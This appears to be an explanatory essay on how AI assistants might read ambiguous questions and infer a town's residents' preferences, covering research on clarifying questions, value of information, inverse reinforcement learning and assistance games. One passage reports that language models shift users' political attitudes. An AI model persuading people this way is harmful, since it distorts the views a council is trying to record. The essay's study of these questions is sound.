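Going with the most likely reading can also fail the same people every time. Suppose 50 of the town's 1,000 residents use wheelchairs, and the library's only step-free entrance is a side door that staff sometimes leave locked. When 15 of the wheelchair users ask the assistant, "Can I get into the library on Saturday?", they want to know about the side door. Another 38 residents, none of whom use wheelchairs, ask the same question to find out the opening hours.

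Wheelchair users are more than seven times as likely as other people to ask the question, but 38 of the 53 people who ask it mean "opening hours". An assistant that always chose that reading would be right 72 per cent of the time, which might look respectable in an evaluation, but it would misinterpret every wheelchair user who asked. If the council then planned from the assistant's records, it would find 53 requests about Saturday opening and none about access.

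Knowing that a particular resident uses a wheelchair would solve the problem in her case. But the assistant would have to store that fact, and it would then start to interpret her other questions in light of it, even those unrelated to her wheelchair.

### Vague questions to research agents

These examples use invented numbers. Researchers now have some measurements of what real people leave out and how AI systems handle it, though these come from requests for information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) examines deep research agents, which are AI systems that search many sources and write a long report with references.

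They began with three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, who used one such agent for two weeks. When an answer disappointed them, the researchers rewrote the question until they were satisfied. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45 per cent lacked some limit of scope, such as a place or a period, 37 per cent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 per cent lacked a preference, such as the format of the answer or the criteria for a comparison. Some lacked more than one of these.

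The participants shared only conversations in which the first answer had been unsatisfactory, so the figures show what was missing from questions that failed but not how often questions fail. There were also only three participants, all with technical training, so the findings may not apply to other people.

The researchers then took detailed questions from three standard collections and removed the same kinds of information from them. They gave the complete and stripped versions to three agents, and another AI model graded every answer against the requirements of the complete question. Removing all of this information lowered average scores by 26 to 65 per cent, depending on the agent and the collection. Removing the scope or the technical terms generally lowered scores more than removing the preferences. In one case, the researchers removed the mention of the operation from a question about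 using a nebulised drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. The agent then wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score halved.

Part of this fall is unavoidable. In another question, the researchers replaced the name of a particular species with "a fungus", and no reader could have worked out which fungus the original meant. The scores therefore depend on how much information the missing words carried as well as how well the agents guessed. How the agents handled the missing information is more revealing, because a careful reader who can't identify the fungus can at least notice that the name is missing. The ranges below cover the three collections, for questions with everything removed.

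| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the worst gaps, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about whether stating assumptions is a good habit. Stating an assumption does at least let the reader see where the answer went wrong.

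Citations were not clearly less accurate when an agent answered a different question from the one the user had in mind. The researchers checked what share of the cited documents supported the claims attached to them, for two of the agents on two of the collections. For DR Tulu, the share was about 50 per cent with the complete questions and 51 per cent with everything removed. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 71 to 69 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, though the figures were unimpressive even with the complete questions. A councillor could therefore check every footnote in a report on "what residents want from the pool" and find no errors, even if the report answered the wrong question.

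When the question was vaguer, fewer of the words the agents searched for came from the user, and more came from neither the user nor anything the agents had read so far. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents fell back on what they had learned in training, which corresponds to their priors in the pool example. A model's priors come from text about many places, so an agent that knows little about this town may fill the gaps with what people elsewhere usually want from a pool.

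The study covered only agents whose search steps the researchers could inspect, and commercial products that hide theirs may handle vague questions differently.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, found a similar effect with questions from a wider public. They collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean websites, such as "How do I remove this?", and paired each with a version that spelled out what the asker had left implicit. Six AI models scored 8 to 22 points higher out of 100 on the explicit versions, with GPT-5 rising from 48 to 58. Letting it search the web with the original questions helped less than making the questions explicit. However, some rewrites also identified what was in the picture, such as the video game it came from, so part of the improvement comes from help with recognising images.

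### Answering several readings at once

An assistant that notices an ambiguity can answer several readings of a request instead of choosing one or delaying the user with a question. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small language model to write out up to five readings of a request, each with its own answer. In one of their examples, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. The model writes out both readings with a database query for each, so the user can quickly see which one she meant.

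For an ambiguous request, the model's training reward was the share of valid answers it found, so finding two out of three earned about 2/3. For a clear request, the reward was divided by the number of answers offered, so a correct answer plus an unnecessary one earned about 1/2. This encouraged the model to list alternatives when they existed and discouraged it from inventing them.

On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every valid answer 74 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the same model when the researchers only instructed it to list the readings. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the figures were 61 and 46 per cent. On a new collection of database requests, the trained model found every valid answer for about half of them. But on clear questions about a passage, only 41 per cent of the answers it offered matched the correct one, because it often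 treated the question as ambiguous when it wasn't. Saparina and Lapata argue that where safety is at stake, offering too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That seems right for a question about medicines, but a resident who wants to know when the library shuts may give up on an assistant that offers her three interpretations of her question.

The method would clearly help the wheelchair users, because "Can I get into the library?" has two meanings and the assistant could answer both in two lines. It would help much less with the question about the pool. The assistant could list several things that "cost" might mean, such as the price of demolition or the net effect on the town's accounts after savings on staff. But a resident who wants the pool closed and one who fears its closure may mean the same thing by the word, so the assistant could answer every reading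 of the question correctly and still not know which side the resident asking is on.

Answering each possible reading of a question has little downside only when the output is information, because a resident who gets two answers can use one and ignore the other. A council that is unsure whether its residents want a pool or somewhere to exercise in company can ask for cost estimates for both, but it can't spend its full €300,000 on each.

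### From questions to political wishes

None of these studies tested whether a system can recognise political wishes. Choi and colleagues screened out political material and questions too subjective to mark, and the other experiments covered subjects such as drinks, films and research topics.

Some of the findings probably still apply to political wishes. A resident who asks for "better street lighting" doesn't say which streets or what hours, much as the junior researchers left out places and periods. A system could fill those gaps without noticing them, and it is no more likely to notice them because the subject is political. But political wishes differ from requests for information in ways that make mistakes harder to find.

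The junior researchers read each answer and could tell when it had missed the point, so they tried again. A resident whose question goes into a log never sees how the system interpreted it. Months later the council publishes a budget that combines the wishes of 1,000 people. If the pool closes, she can't tell whether the system misread her or her neighbours wanted something else.

The experiments also had some kind of answer key, such as a list of valid database queries or a checklist for a good reply. For a wish at Taylor's first level, there may be no definite answer to put in the key. If Marta has never thought of an exercise class in the library, a report that she wants one is only a suggestion.

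Grice's assumption that people are cooperating is also less reliable in politics. A councillor who asks in a public meeting what it would cost to close the pool may already know the figure and want his opponents to say it aloud. And just as residents might exaggerate complaints to get their street repaired, a swimming club that knew the council was counting questions could get fifty members to ask when the pool will reopen. The rates of asking that the town had estimated the year before would then no longer apply.

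The town could avoid much of this by reporting questions to the council as questions. For example, it could report that 130 people asked in March what it would cost to close the pool. That is true whatever they had in mind, and it gives the council a good reason to publish the figure. Reporting that these people supported closing the pool would be false, and it could do harm even before anyone acted on it. Residents who want to keep the pool would learn that asking about closure counts as support for it, and might stop asking.

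## Deciding when to ask back

People seldom volunteer political opinions to an AI assistant. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. Users mostly wanted information or help with documents, and far fewer stated a view. A council that wants to know what residents think about the pool would therefore learn little if it waited for them to bring it up.

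Its assistant could instead ask residents what they want. When a resident asks what it would cost to close the pool, the assistant could ask whether she wants it closed, wants it kept or only wants the figure. But someone who only wants a number may resent being questioned, so the assistant needs a way to decide which questions are worth her time.

### What an answer is worth

Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard worked out the standard method in the 1960s. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a question *q*, with *a* standing for each possible answer and *d* for each thing the assistant could do,

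VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*a*) × max E[score of *d* | *a*] − max E[score of *d*]

The value of asking is the expected score of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected score of the best action now. The assistant should ask if this difference is larger than the penalty for asking.

Suppose the assistant must decide what stance, if any, to enter in the council's records for the resident who asked about closure. A correct stance scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and recording nothing scores 0. Given her question, the probability is 0.46 that she wants closure, 0.38 that she fears it and 0.15 that she is only curious. Recording that she wants closure would score −0.08 on average, and recording that she wants to keep the pool would score −0.23, so the best choice now is to record nothing.

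If she answers truthfully, the assistant can record the right stance whenever she has one, which is about 85 per cent of the time, and record nothing otherwise. Its expected score rises from 0 to about 0.85, so asking is worthwhile unless the penalty for a question, measured in the same units, is greater than that. A council that would rather ask residents five needless questions than make one false record is setting that penalty at 0.2 or less.

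The value of a question depends on what the assistant will do with the answer. If it will only look up the cost of closure, the question has no value, however interested the council may be.

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose that four in five residents tell the truth, and that the rest are equally likely to give either of the other two answers. Of the 130 people who ask about closure, 55 then say they want it, and 48 of them mean it. Recording closure for all 55 scores 48 − 7 = 41. Another 48 say they want to keep the pool, and 40 of them mean it, so recording their answers scores 40 − 8 = 32. The assistant records nothing for the 27 who say they have no view. The total is 73 points, or 0.56 per person.

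| How residents answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| Everyone tells the truth | 0.85 |
| The form has no "no view" option, so the curious pick a side at random | 0.69 |
| Four in five tell the truth | 0.56 |
| Half tell the truth | 0.13 |

The question is still worth asking in the first three cases if it costs 0.2. If only one in three residents told the truth, their answers would be no more informative than random ones, so the question would be worthless.

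If asking carries no penalty, a question can't lower the expected score in this calculation, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explains that this holds only if the question changes what the assistant knows without changing its options or their value. That is a safe assumption when a travel assistant asks which airport someone prefers, but much less safe when a council asks people what they think about a pool.

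### Fewer questions, asked earlier

Many systems ask questions until their confidence is high enough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their value-of-information method with several alternatives. In one test, an assistant prepared meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, the method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, against 44 per cent for a model that earlier researchers had trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it only matched an assistant that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions. No real people took part, so the study can't show how people would feel about being asked.

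The method also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because a correction gives much the same information as a reply. The town's assistant could likewise record everyone who asked as wanting closure, tell them so and invite corrections. Only 54 per cent of them would need to write back, but if half of those ignored the message, 35 of the 130 records would stay false. Corrections would also be useless after the council had demolished the pool.

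*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right (2026)* studied AI agents on long tasks and found that information about the goal helps only if it arrives within roughly the first tenth of the work, while an agent can still recover from a missing input about halfway through. In 300 sessions where the models chose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one model never asked at all. The town should likewise find out whether residents want a pool or just a place to exercise together before it pays engineers to estimate the cost of the repair.

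Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, found that the calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned rule for when to ask in 18 of 20 conditions, in games, medical diagnosis and shopping. But the formula averages over a list of possible answers, so to keep the sums manageable they restricted their agents to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. This matters for politics because the list may leave out something a person would accept. If Marta, who asked when the pool would reopen, would be happy with an exercise class in the library, a multiple-choice question that omits that option won't reveal it.

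### Training an assistant to ask

Developers can train a model on the results of asking questions instead of calculating the value of each question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, October 2026) takes this approach for image generation.

The researchers started with very detailed descriptions of photographs. An AI model broke each description into separate details, such as the colour of a car. The researchers then hid between 1 and 15 details, favouring the important ones, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, a fairly small language model called Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. It could question a simulated user, another model that had the full description but was told to answer only what it was asked. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and a judge model checked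 which hidden details it included.

The reward was the share of hidden details the assistant recovered, so recovering seven out of ten scored 0.7. The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced what it did in the attempts that scored above average. Details it could guess without asking turned up in most attempts, so recovering them did little to raise an attempt above the average.

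On 78 new requests, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2 per cent when they could ask a patient simulated user one question per hidden detail. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 per cent and the trained one 13.6 per cent, so the training had improved the questions rather than the guesses. When trained assistants decided for themselves when to stop asking, they still asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number.

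The preregistered study with real people had 76 participants and 456 sessions. In each session, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they wanted, up to 15. Each participant used both versions of the assistant, without knowing what the final description would contain.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity of the image to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
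| Gain in similarity of the description to the full one | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Minutes taken | 8.9 | 7.3 |

The similarity gains roughly doubled, and the process took less time, with fewer but longer questions. But the gains are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score doesn't show that anyone was more satisfied.

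There is some evidence from programming too. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) trained a small model to ask about vague coding requests. Student programmers compared its questions with an untrained model's in 100 cases, and preferred the trained model's for precision in 68. All the requests were deliberately vague, so the study doesn't show how often the questions would be a nuisance.

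The image study worked because a full specification existed. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, and the researchers could calculate the reward because they had hidden the details themselves. Marta has no full specification of the budget she wants. This reward also wouldn't encourage an assistant to help her form a view, because it is given only for details that existed at the start. Pranav M R and colleagues say that people often delegate when their preferences are uncertain or still changing, and that their conclusions need further testing in those cases.

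### Asking without an answer key

An older experiment came closer to political questions, because no complete description of what participants wanted existed. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what should count as a valid email address. The participants then judged new cases, and the model tried to predict their judgements. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. The study had 388 participants across all its methods.

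Yes-or-no questions from the model led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three topics, although the study was too small to establish this for the bread topic. People found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. He had stated a rule without thinking of the cases it would exclude. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a similar gap between stated priorities and actual ratings in a public dataset. In a survey, 1,396 people had said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them, and they had then rated real answers. Features that weren't in the survey, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as measures of the seven qualities were.

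So the town would learn more from concrete questions than abstract ones. Almost everyone will agree that accessibility matters, but far fewer may agree to shut the library on Saturdays to pay for a ramp outside the clinic.

### Views that the question creates

Concrete questions don't help if the person has no view yet. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues reported asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act". About a third gave an opinion, though no such law existed.

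Wording can also change the answers of people who do have a view. In 1941, the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 62 per cent of Americans thought the country should *not allow* public speeches against democracy. When he asked a comparable group whether it should *forbid* them, only 46 per cent said yes, though both questions describe the same policy. The form of the task has a similar effect. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence (2024)* points out that a perfectly rational person should produce the same order whether choosing between pairs of items or ranking the whole list, but that real people are very unlikely to, partly because they favour items near the start or end of a list.

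The value-of-information formula leaves out this effect. When the town's form offers only "close" and "keep", the 20 curious residents are recorded as having a stance, and the council can't tell them from the other 110.

One remedy is to let people answer in their own words. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, argue that fixed options can suggest ideas to people as well as miss the ones they already have. They had an AI interview Germans about migration for roughly ten minutes each, before a standard survey. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and FDP, gave fairly similar answers on an 11-point scale from easier to tighter immigration, averaging 5.2 and 6.6. But social cohesion made up 19 per cent of what SPD supporters raised in the interviews and 9 per cent of what FDP supporters raised, a difference that a scale would not have revealed.

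An AI interviewer still influences the conversation by choosing which remarks to follow up. Wuttke and colleagues instructed theirs to stay neutral, and participants generally rated it as impartial. But when the researchers tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 shortly before the study, the interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that interviews became far too long, so they kept GPT-4o. If a town updated its assistant halfway through a consultation, the answers from before and after the update might not be comparable.

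Even a neutral conversation with an AI can affect when people reconsider their opinions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about their reasons and assumptions without supplying arguments, while others reflected in writing or watched an unrelated video. An AI model that scored the messages rated the AI groups' discussions 0.31 standard deviations better than the video groups'. The AI groups' opinions changed after the chat with the AI, whereas the other groups' opinions changed after the discussion. A council that collected opinions just before the discussion would therefore have got the AI groups' opinions after they had reconsidered and the other groups'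 opinions before.

Other systems are designed to help groups agree. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, reads the opinions of a group's members, drafts joint statements and predicts which one they will endorse. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation? (2026)* reports that groups were less divided after using it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the system's statements, but it also collects objections. One critic, Volpe, argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Several critics hold that endorsement is not a sufficient test unless participants can trace and contest how the system represented them.

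*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models (2025)* concludes from a preregistered experiment that language models also persuade users, influencing their political attitudes. The experiment used the most conservative-leaning and most liberal-leaning models for each topic, so the finding applies less directly to an interviewer instructed to be neutral.

Defenders of AI interviewers can reasonably reply that questioning doesn't always shift views. Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared the final judgements of people whom the model had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no difference in the proportions answering yes. That is reassuring for the questions about bread and email addresses, but individual changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

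The other is that a changed view may be a better one. If Marta learns during an interview that her clinic's bus depends on the roads, and so ranks them first, the assistant has brought her closer to her considered preference. It would be perverse to discard her answer because a conversation influenced it. But it is hard to distinguish this kind of change from one she would disown if she knew its cause, such as the roads being first on the list.

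The town can test for some of these causes by varying the question at random. Suppose that 58 per cent of residents choose the pool when it comes first on the list and 46 per cent when it comes last. The average is 52 per cent, but the council would be unwise to call that a majority, because the order alone shifted the result by 12 percentage points. The council could also ask people again a month later, without the assistant, to see which changes lasted. Neither test would catch a bias that was the same in every version.

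### Answers with a purpose

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the user and the assistant want the same thing, so the user has no reason to mislead it. That assumption fits somebody ordering breakfast, but not a resident competing with her neighbours for €500,000.

A resident might most want the library but also enjoy the pool. If the assistant asks whether she'd be content with the pool, the honest answer is yes. But a yes might help the pool reach €300,000 and leave too little for the library, so she has a reason to say no. The unreliable answers in the table had random errors, whereas hers would favour the library. If every library supporter reasons the same way, these errors add up.

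No single reliability figure would fix this, because she gains by lying only if the council counts the replies, so they become less trustworthy as the council gives them more weight.

### Who replies

Suppose everyone who replies is truthful, but people who want to keep the pool care more. Of the 60 askers who want closure, 40 per cent answer the assistant's question, and of the 50 who fear it, 80 per cent do. The council hears from 24 people who want closure and 40 who fear it. The assistant's score is excellent because every record is correct, yet nearly two-thirds of askers with a stance appear to want to keep the pool, when only 45 per cent do.

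Losses on that scale are realistic. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to interviews but could analyse only 571. They lost about a quarter because they couldn't match interviews to surveys, a fault that better software would fix. Others gave up, especially when they had to speak rather than type. Those who typed wrote less and less after about the tenth exchange, and many said they'd prefer an ordinary survey next time, even though they had rated the interview well.

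Distrust of AI probably matters too. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution (2026)* describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those sceptical of AI. A town that used an AI interviewer to ask residents whether AI should set the budget would probably miss many of those who objected.

The date of the interview could also affect what people say. Zu found that American users took sides more often, and in more extreme terms, after the 2024 presidential election was called, while comparable conversations elsewhere didn't change. Opinions about the pool will probably sound stronger in the week a child nearly drowns in the river.

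### Being asked makes people check less

Clarifying questions affect how carefully people read what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Each decision had firm requirements, for instance that somebody could install the lock within a week. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements.

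Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the part of the recommendation that a question had addressed, perhaps because the assistant had visibly followed the preference they had just given. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a survey about trust would not have detected these effects.

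If the town interviewed residents about the budget before sending them a draft, it might well get fewer objections than if it had asked them nothing. The council couldn't take the drop in objections as approval, because some residents would have assumed that an assistant that had interviewed them so carefully must have got the ramps right.

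## Inferring preferences nobody has stated

A town can also try to learn what residents want by watching what they do. Library cards, swimming tickets and bus passes already record much of this behaviour, including that of people who never answer a survey. Computer scientists call the standard method inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, that would explain the observed behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest score.

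This only works with an assumption about how people choose. The most common one is noisy rationality, under which people usually pick what they value most but sometimes slip:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × U(choice))

Here U is how much the person values an option, and β is how reliably she picks the better one. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very large she almost never makes a mistake.

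Suppose a resident spends four of every five free afternoons at the library and the fifth at the pool. Under the formula, this 4-to-1 ratio means that β times the difference in value is about 1.39. If β is 1, she values the library 1.39 units more than the pool, and if β is 2, only 0.69 units more. Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value. They are even consistent with a β of −1, which would mean that she prefers the pool but tends to choose what she likes less.

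People's mistakes make their preferences harder to infer from their behavior, because many of those mistakes aren't random. If a resident means to visit the library every Saturday but always puts it off, a system that assumes mistakes are random will conclude that she doesn't want to go.

### The man who never goes to the library

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, habits and errors. Even an observer who knew exactly how the person would behave in every possible situation couldn't identify the reward function from behaviour alone, because any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Such a planner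 always exists, since a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour anyway.

Suppose Pavel lives opposite the town's library and has never gone in.

| What Pavel wants | How he chooses | What would serve him |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings at home, because books bore him | Sensibly | Spending the library's money elsewhere |
| To read in the library | Sensibly, but he thinks membership costs €50 | Telling him it is free |
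| To read in the library | He puts it off every day | Perhaps a reading group that expects him on Tuesdays |
| Nothing | By fixed routine | Nothing |
| To be in the library more than anywhere else | He always picks what he wants least | Anything that gets him inside |

All five rows predict that Pavel stays out of the library, and they give the council different advice.

Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

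1. Any pair that fits Pavel has to generate his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. A few extra lines turn that program into the fourth row of the table, where he wants nothing and follows a routine. A few different lines give a Pavel whose only goal, at every moment, is to do exactly what he is doing.
3. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
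4. Two minus signs turn any sensible pair into its opposite, by reversing the goal and making the planner pursue the worst result. The opposite is hardly any longer.

We therefore can't tell whether a man wants to use the library or avoid it by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also think simplicity favours the empty explanations over the sensible ones, though they argue for this without proving it. A sensible explanation is long because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make any explanation short.

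Despite this result, neighbours judge each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions can't have been learned from observation alone. Even a mild normative assumption makes evidence useful again. For example, the town could put a leaflet through Pavel's door saying that membership is free. If he joined the next day, anyone who assumes that people respond sensibly to news would conclude that he had wanted to join and was misinformed.

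*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a broader assumption, "resource rationality", that people use their limited time, memory and attention about as well as they can. A system that assumed this would give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. It would also assign a very low probability to the last Pavel in the table, because people rarely put effort into defeating themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out.

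Even if it worked, it would mainly remove the absurd explanations. The first three rows, which are the ones councillors would argue about, would all survive because boredom, a false belief and a habit of delay are normal in people with limited attention. People also differ in their normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A council that infers residents' wishes from library cards therefore has to choose an assumption, such as counting people who never visit as uninterested, and residents can dispute that choice only if the council publishes it.

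### The assistance game

Pavel doesn't know that anyone is studying him, but people who do know can help an observer understand them. A second approach builds on this. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher for a robot. A better teacher would stop to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

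"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models help as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The person's goal, θ, determines a score that both players share. Only she knows θ, but both know how likely each possible value was at the start. Each player acts, sees what the other has done, and acts again. Because the score depends on her actual goal, the robot gains nothing by pursuing a mistaken guess, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections. In a related model, the off-switch game, it may also have a reason to let her turn it off.

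One of their examples shows why teaching helps. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every value of θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand and hers is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips.

If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that takes this as ordinary self-interested behaviour learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she hardly minds which she gets. It then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, or 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

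For years researchers could solve such games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. It predicts what the player will do and which blocks belong in the house, then searches through possible moves to choose one.

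In tests with a simulated player and unfamiliar houses, the player alone completed 71 per cent of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair completed 80 per cent, and the player placed or broke 158. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high, and when the human player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

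An assistance game assumes that the person knows her goal. This fits Minecraft players, who have a finished house in mind. But someone who has never considered how much swimming she would give up for a ramp has no preference θ for the assistant to discover. An assistance game can more easily represent her as uncertain about facts, such as what the repair will cost, than as undecided about what matters to her.

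The robot's uncertainty also covers only the goal. The robot still needs a model of how people with each goal would behave, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to that model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that what the robot learns from one action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

Suppose the town's system starts with a 50 per cent probability that Pavel wants the library. It assumes that people who want it visit in 30 per cent of weeks, and people who don't visit in 2 per cent. After ten weeks without a visit, it puts the probability that he wants the library at 3 per cent. If he does want it but stays away because he thinks it costs €50, that estimate is wrong, and each further week without a visit pushes it closer to zero. The system can't correct the error because it allows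 for uncertainty about what he wants but treats its assumption about how he chooses as certain.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that a basic version of the game also assumes that the person can compare any two options and that both players know the statistical pattern of her errors. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the first assumption. A machine that doesn't know *which* utility function a person has is still certain that she has one. If Berlin was right that some values have no common measure, the "true" function the machine is trying to estimate doesn't exist.

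That objection is fair, but an assistant that can revise its guess about which house a player wants is still better in practice than one that can't, whether or not a utility function is the right description of the player. The objection matters more when the assistant has to weigh a pool against ramps than when it has to decide how high to build a wall.

The game also has only one person. With several people, each may mislead the robot to steer its help toward what she wants. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, explore whether having to act against one's own wishes would discourage this. A resident who wanted to fake a love of the library would have to spend afternoons there, whereas ticking a box would take almost no effort.

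### Whether preferences are the right target

Suppose a system could infer every resident's preferences without error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that satisfying them would still be the wrong aim. It calls the usual view "preferentist" and divides it into four claims that people often hold together:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility.
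- Aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

Against the first claim, it points to choices in which a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. Its example is someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A simple test for such cases is to improve one option slightly. Suppose Marta can't say whether she would rather have the pool or the ramps. If she valued them equally, a small extra, such as a free towel with every swim, should tip her towards the pool. If she still can't say, she has no ranking of the two, not even as equals. A utility function can't represent that, because it has to give each option a number.

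Some wishes also concern the past. If the council promised a youth centre last year, a resident may want the town to keep its word even if she would now prefer something else. Reward functions usually score the present situation, so they miss this wish unless the designer includes old promises in the description of that situation.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers a different, three-step model of a decision. A person first judges the options separately by each value she cares about, such as health or fairness. She then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, perhaps leaving some options unranked, and finally she chooses. A system that modelled Marta this way could tell the council that she ranks the pool first for health and the ramps first for fairness, and hasn't decided between them. A single score would hide that she is undecided, and the councillors would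 have to decide for her without knowing it.

A defender of utility functions can reply that the town has to pass a budget, so somebody must trade health against fairness. Utility functions are also compact. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that any replacement would have to be compact too, since a complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give no guidance about new choices. A utility function is probably good enough for predicting which evening a resident would like the library to stay open.

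The proposed alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. For the town's assistant, these might be the standards of a good clerk, who passes on residents' views accurately, admits when she is guessing and has no favourites. Residents who want different projects could accept the same standards, and an auditor could check whether the assistant meets them without having to work out what each resident ultimately wants.

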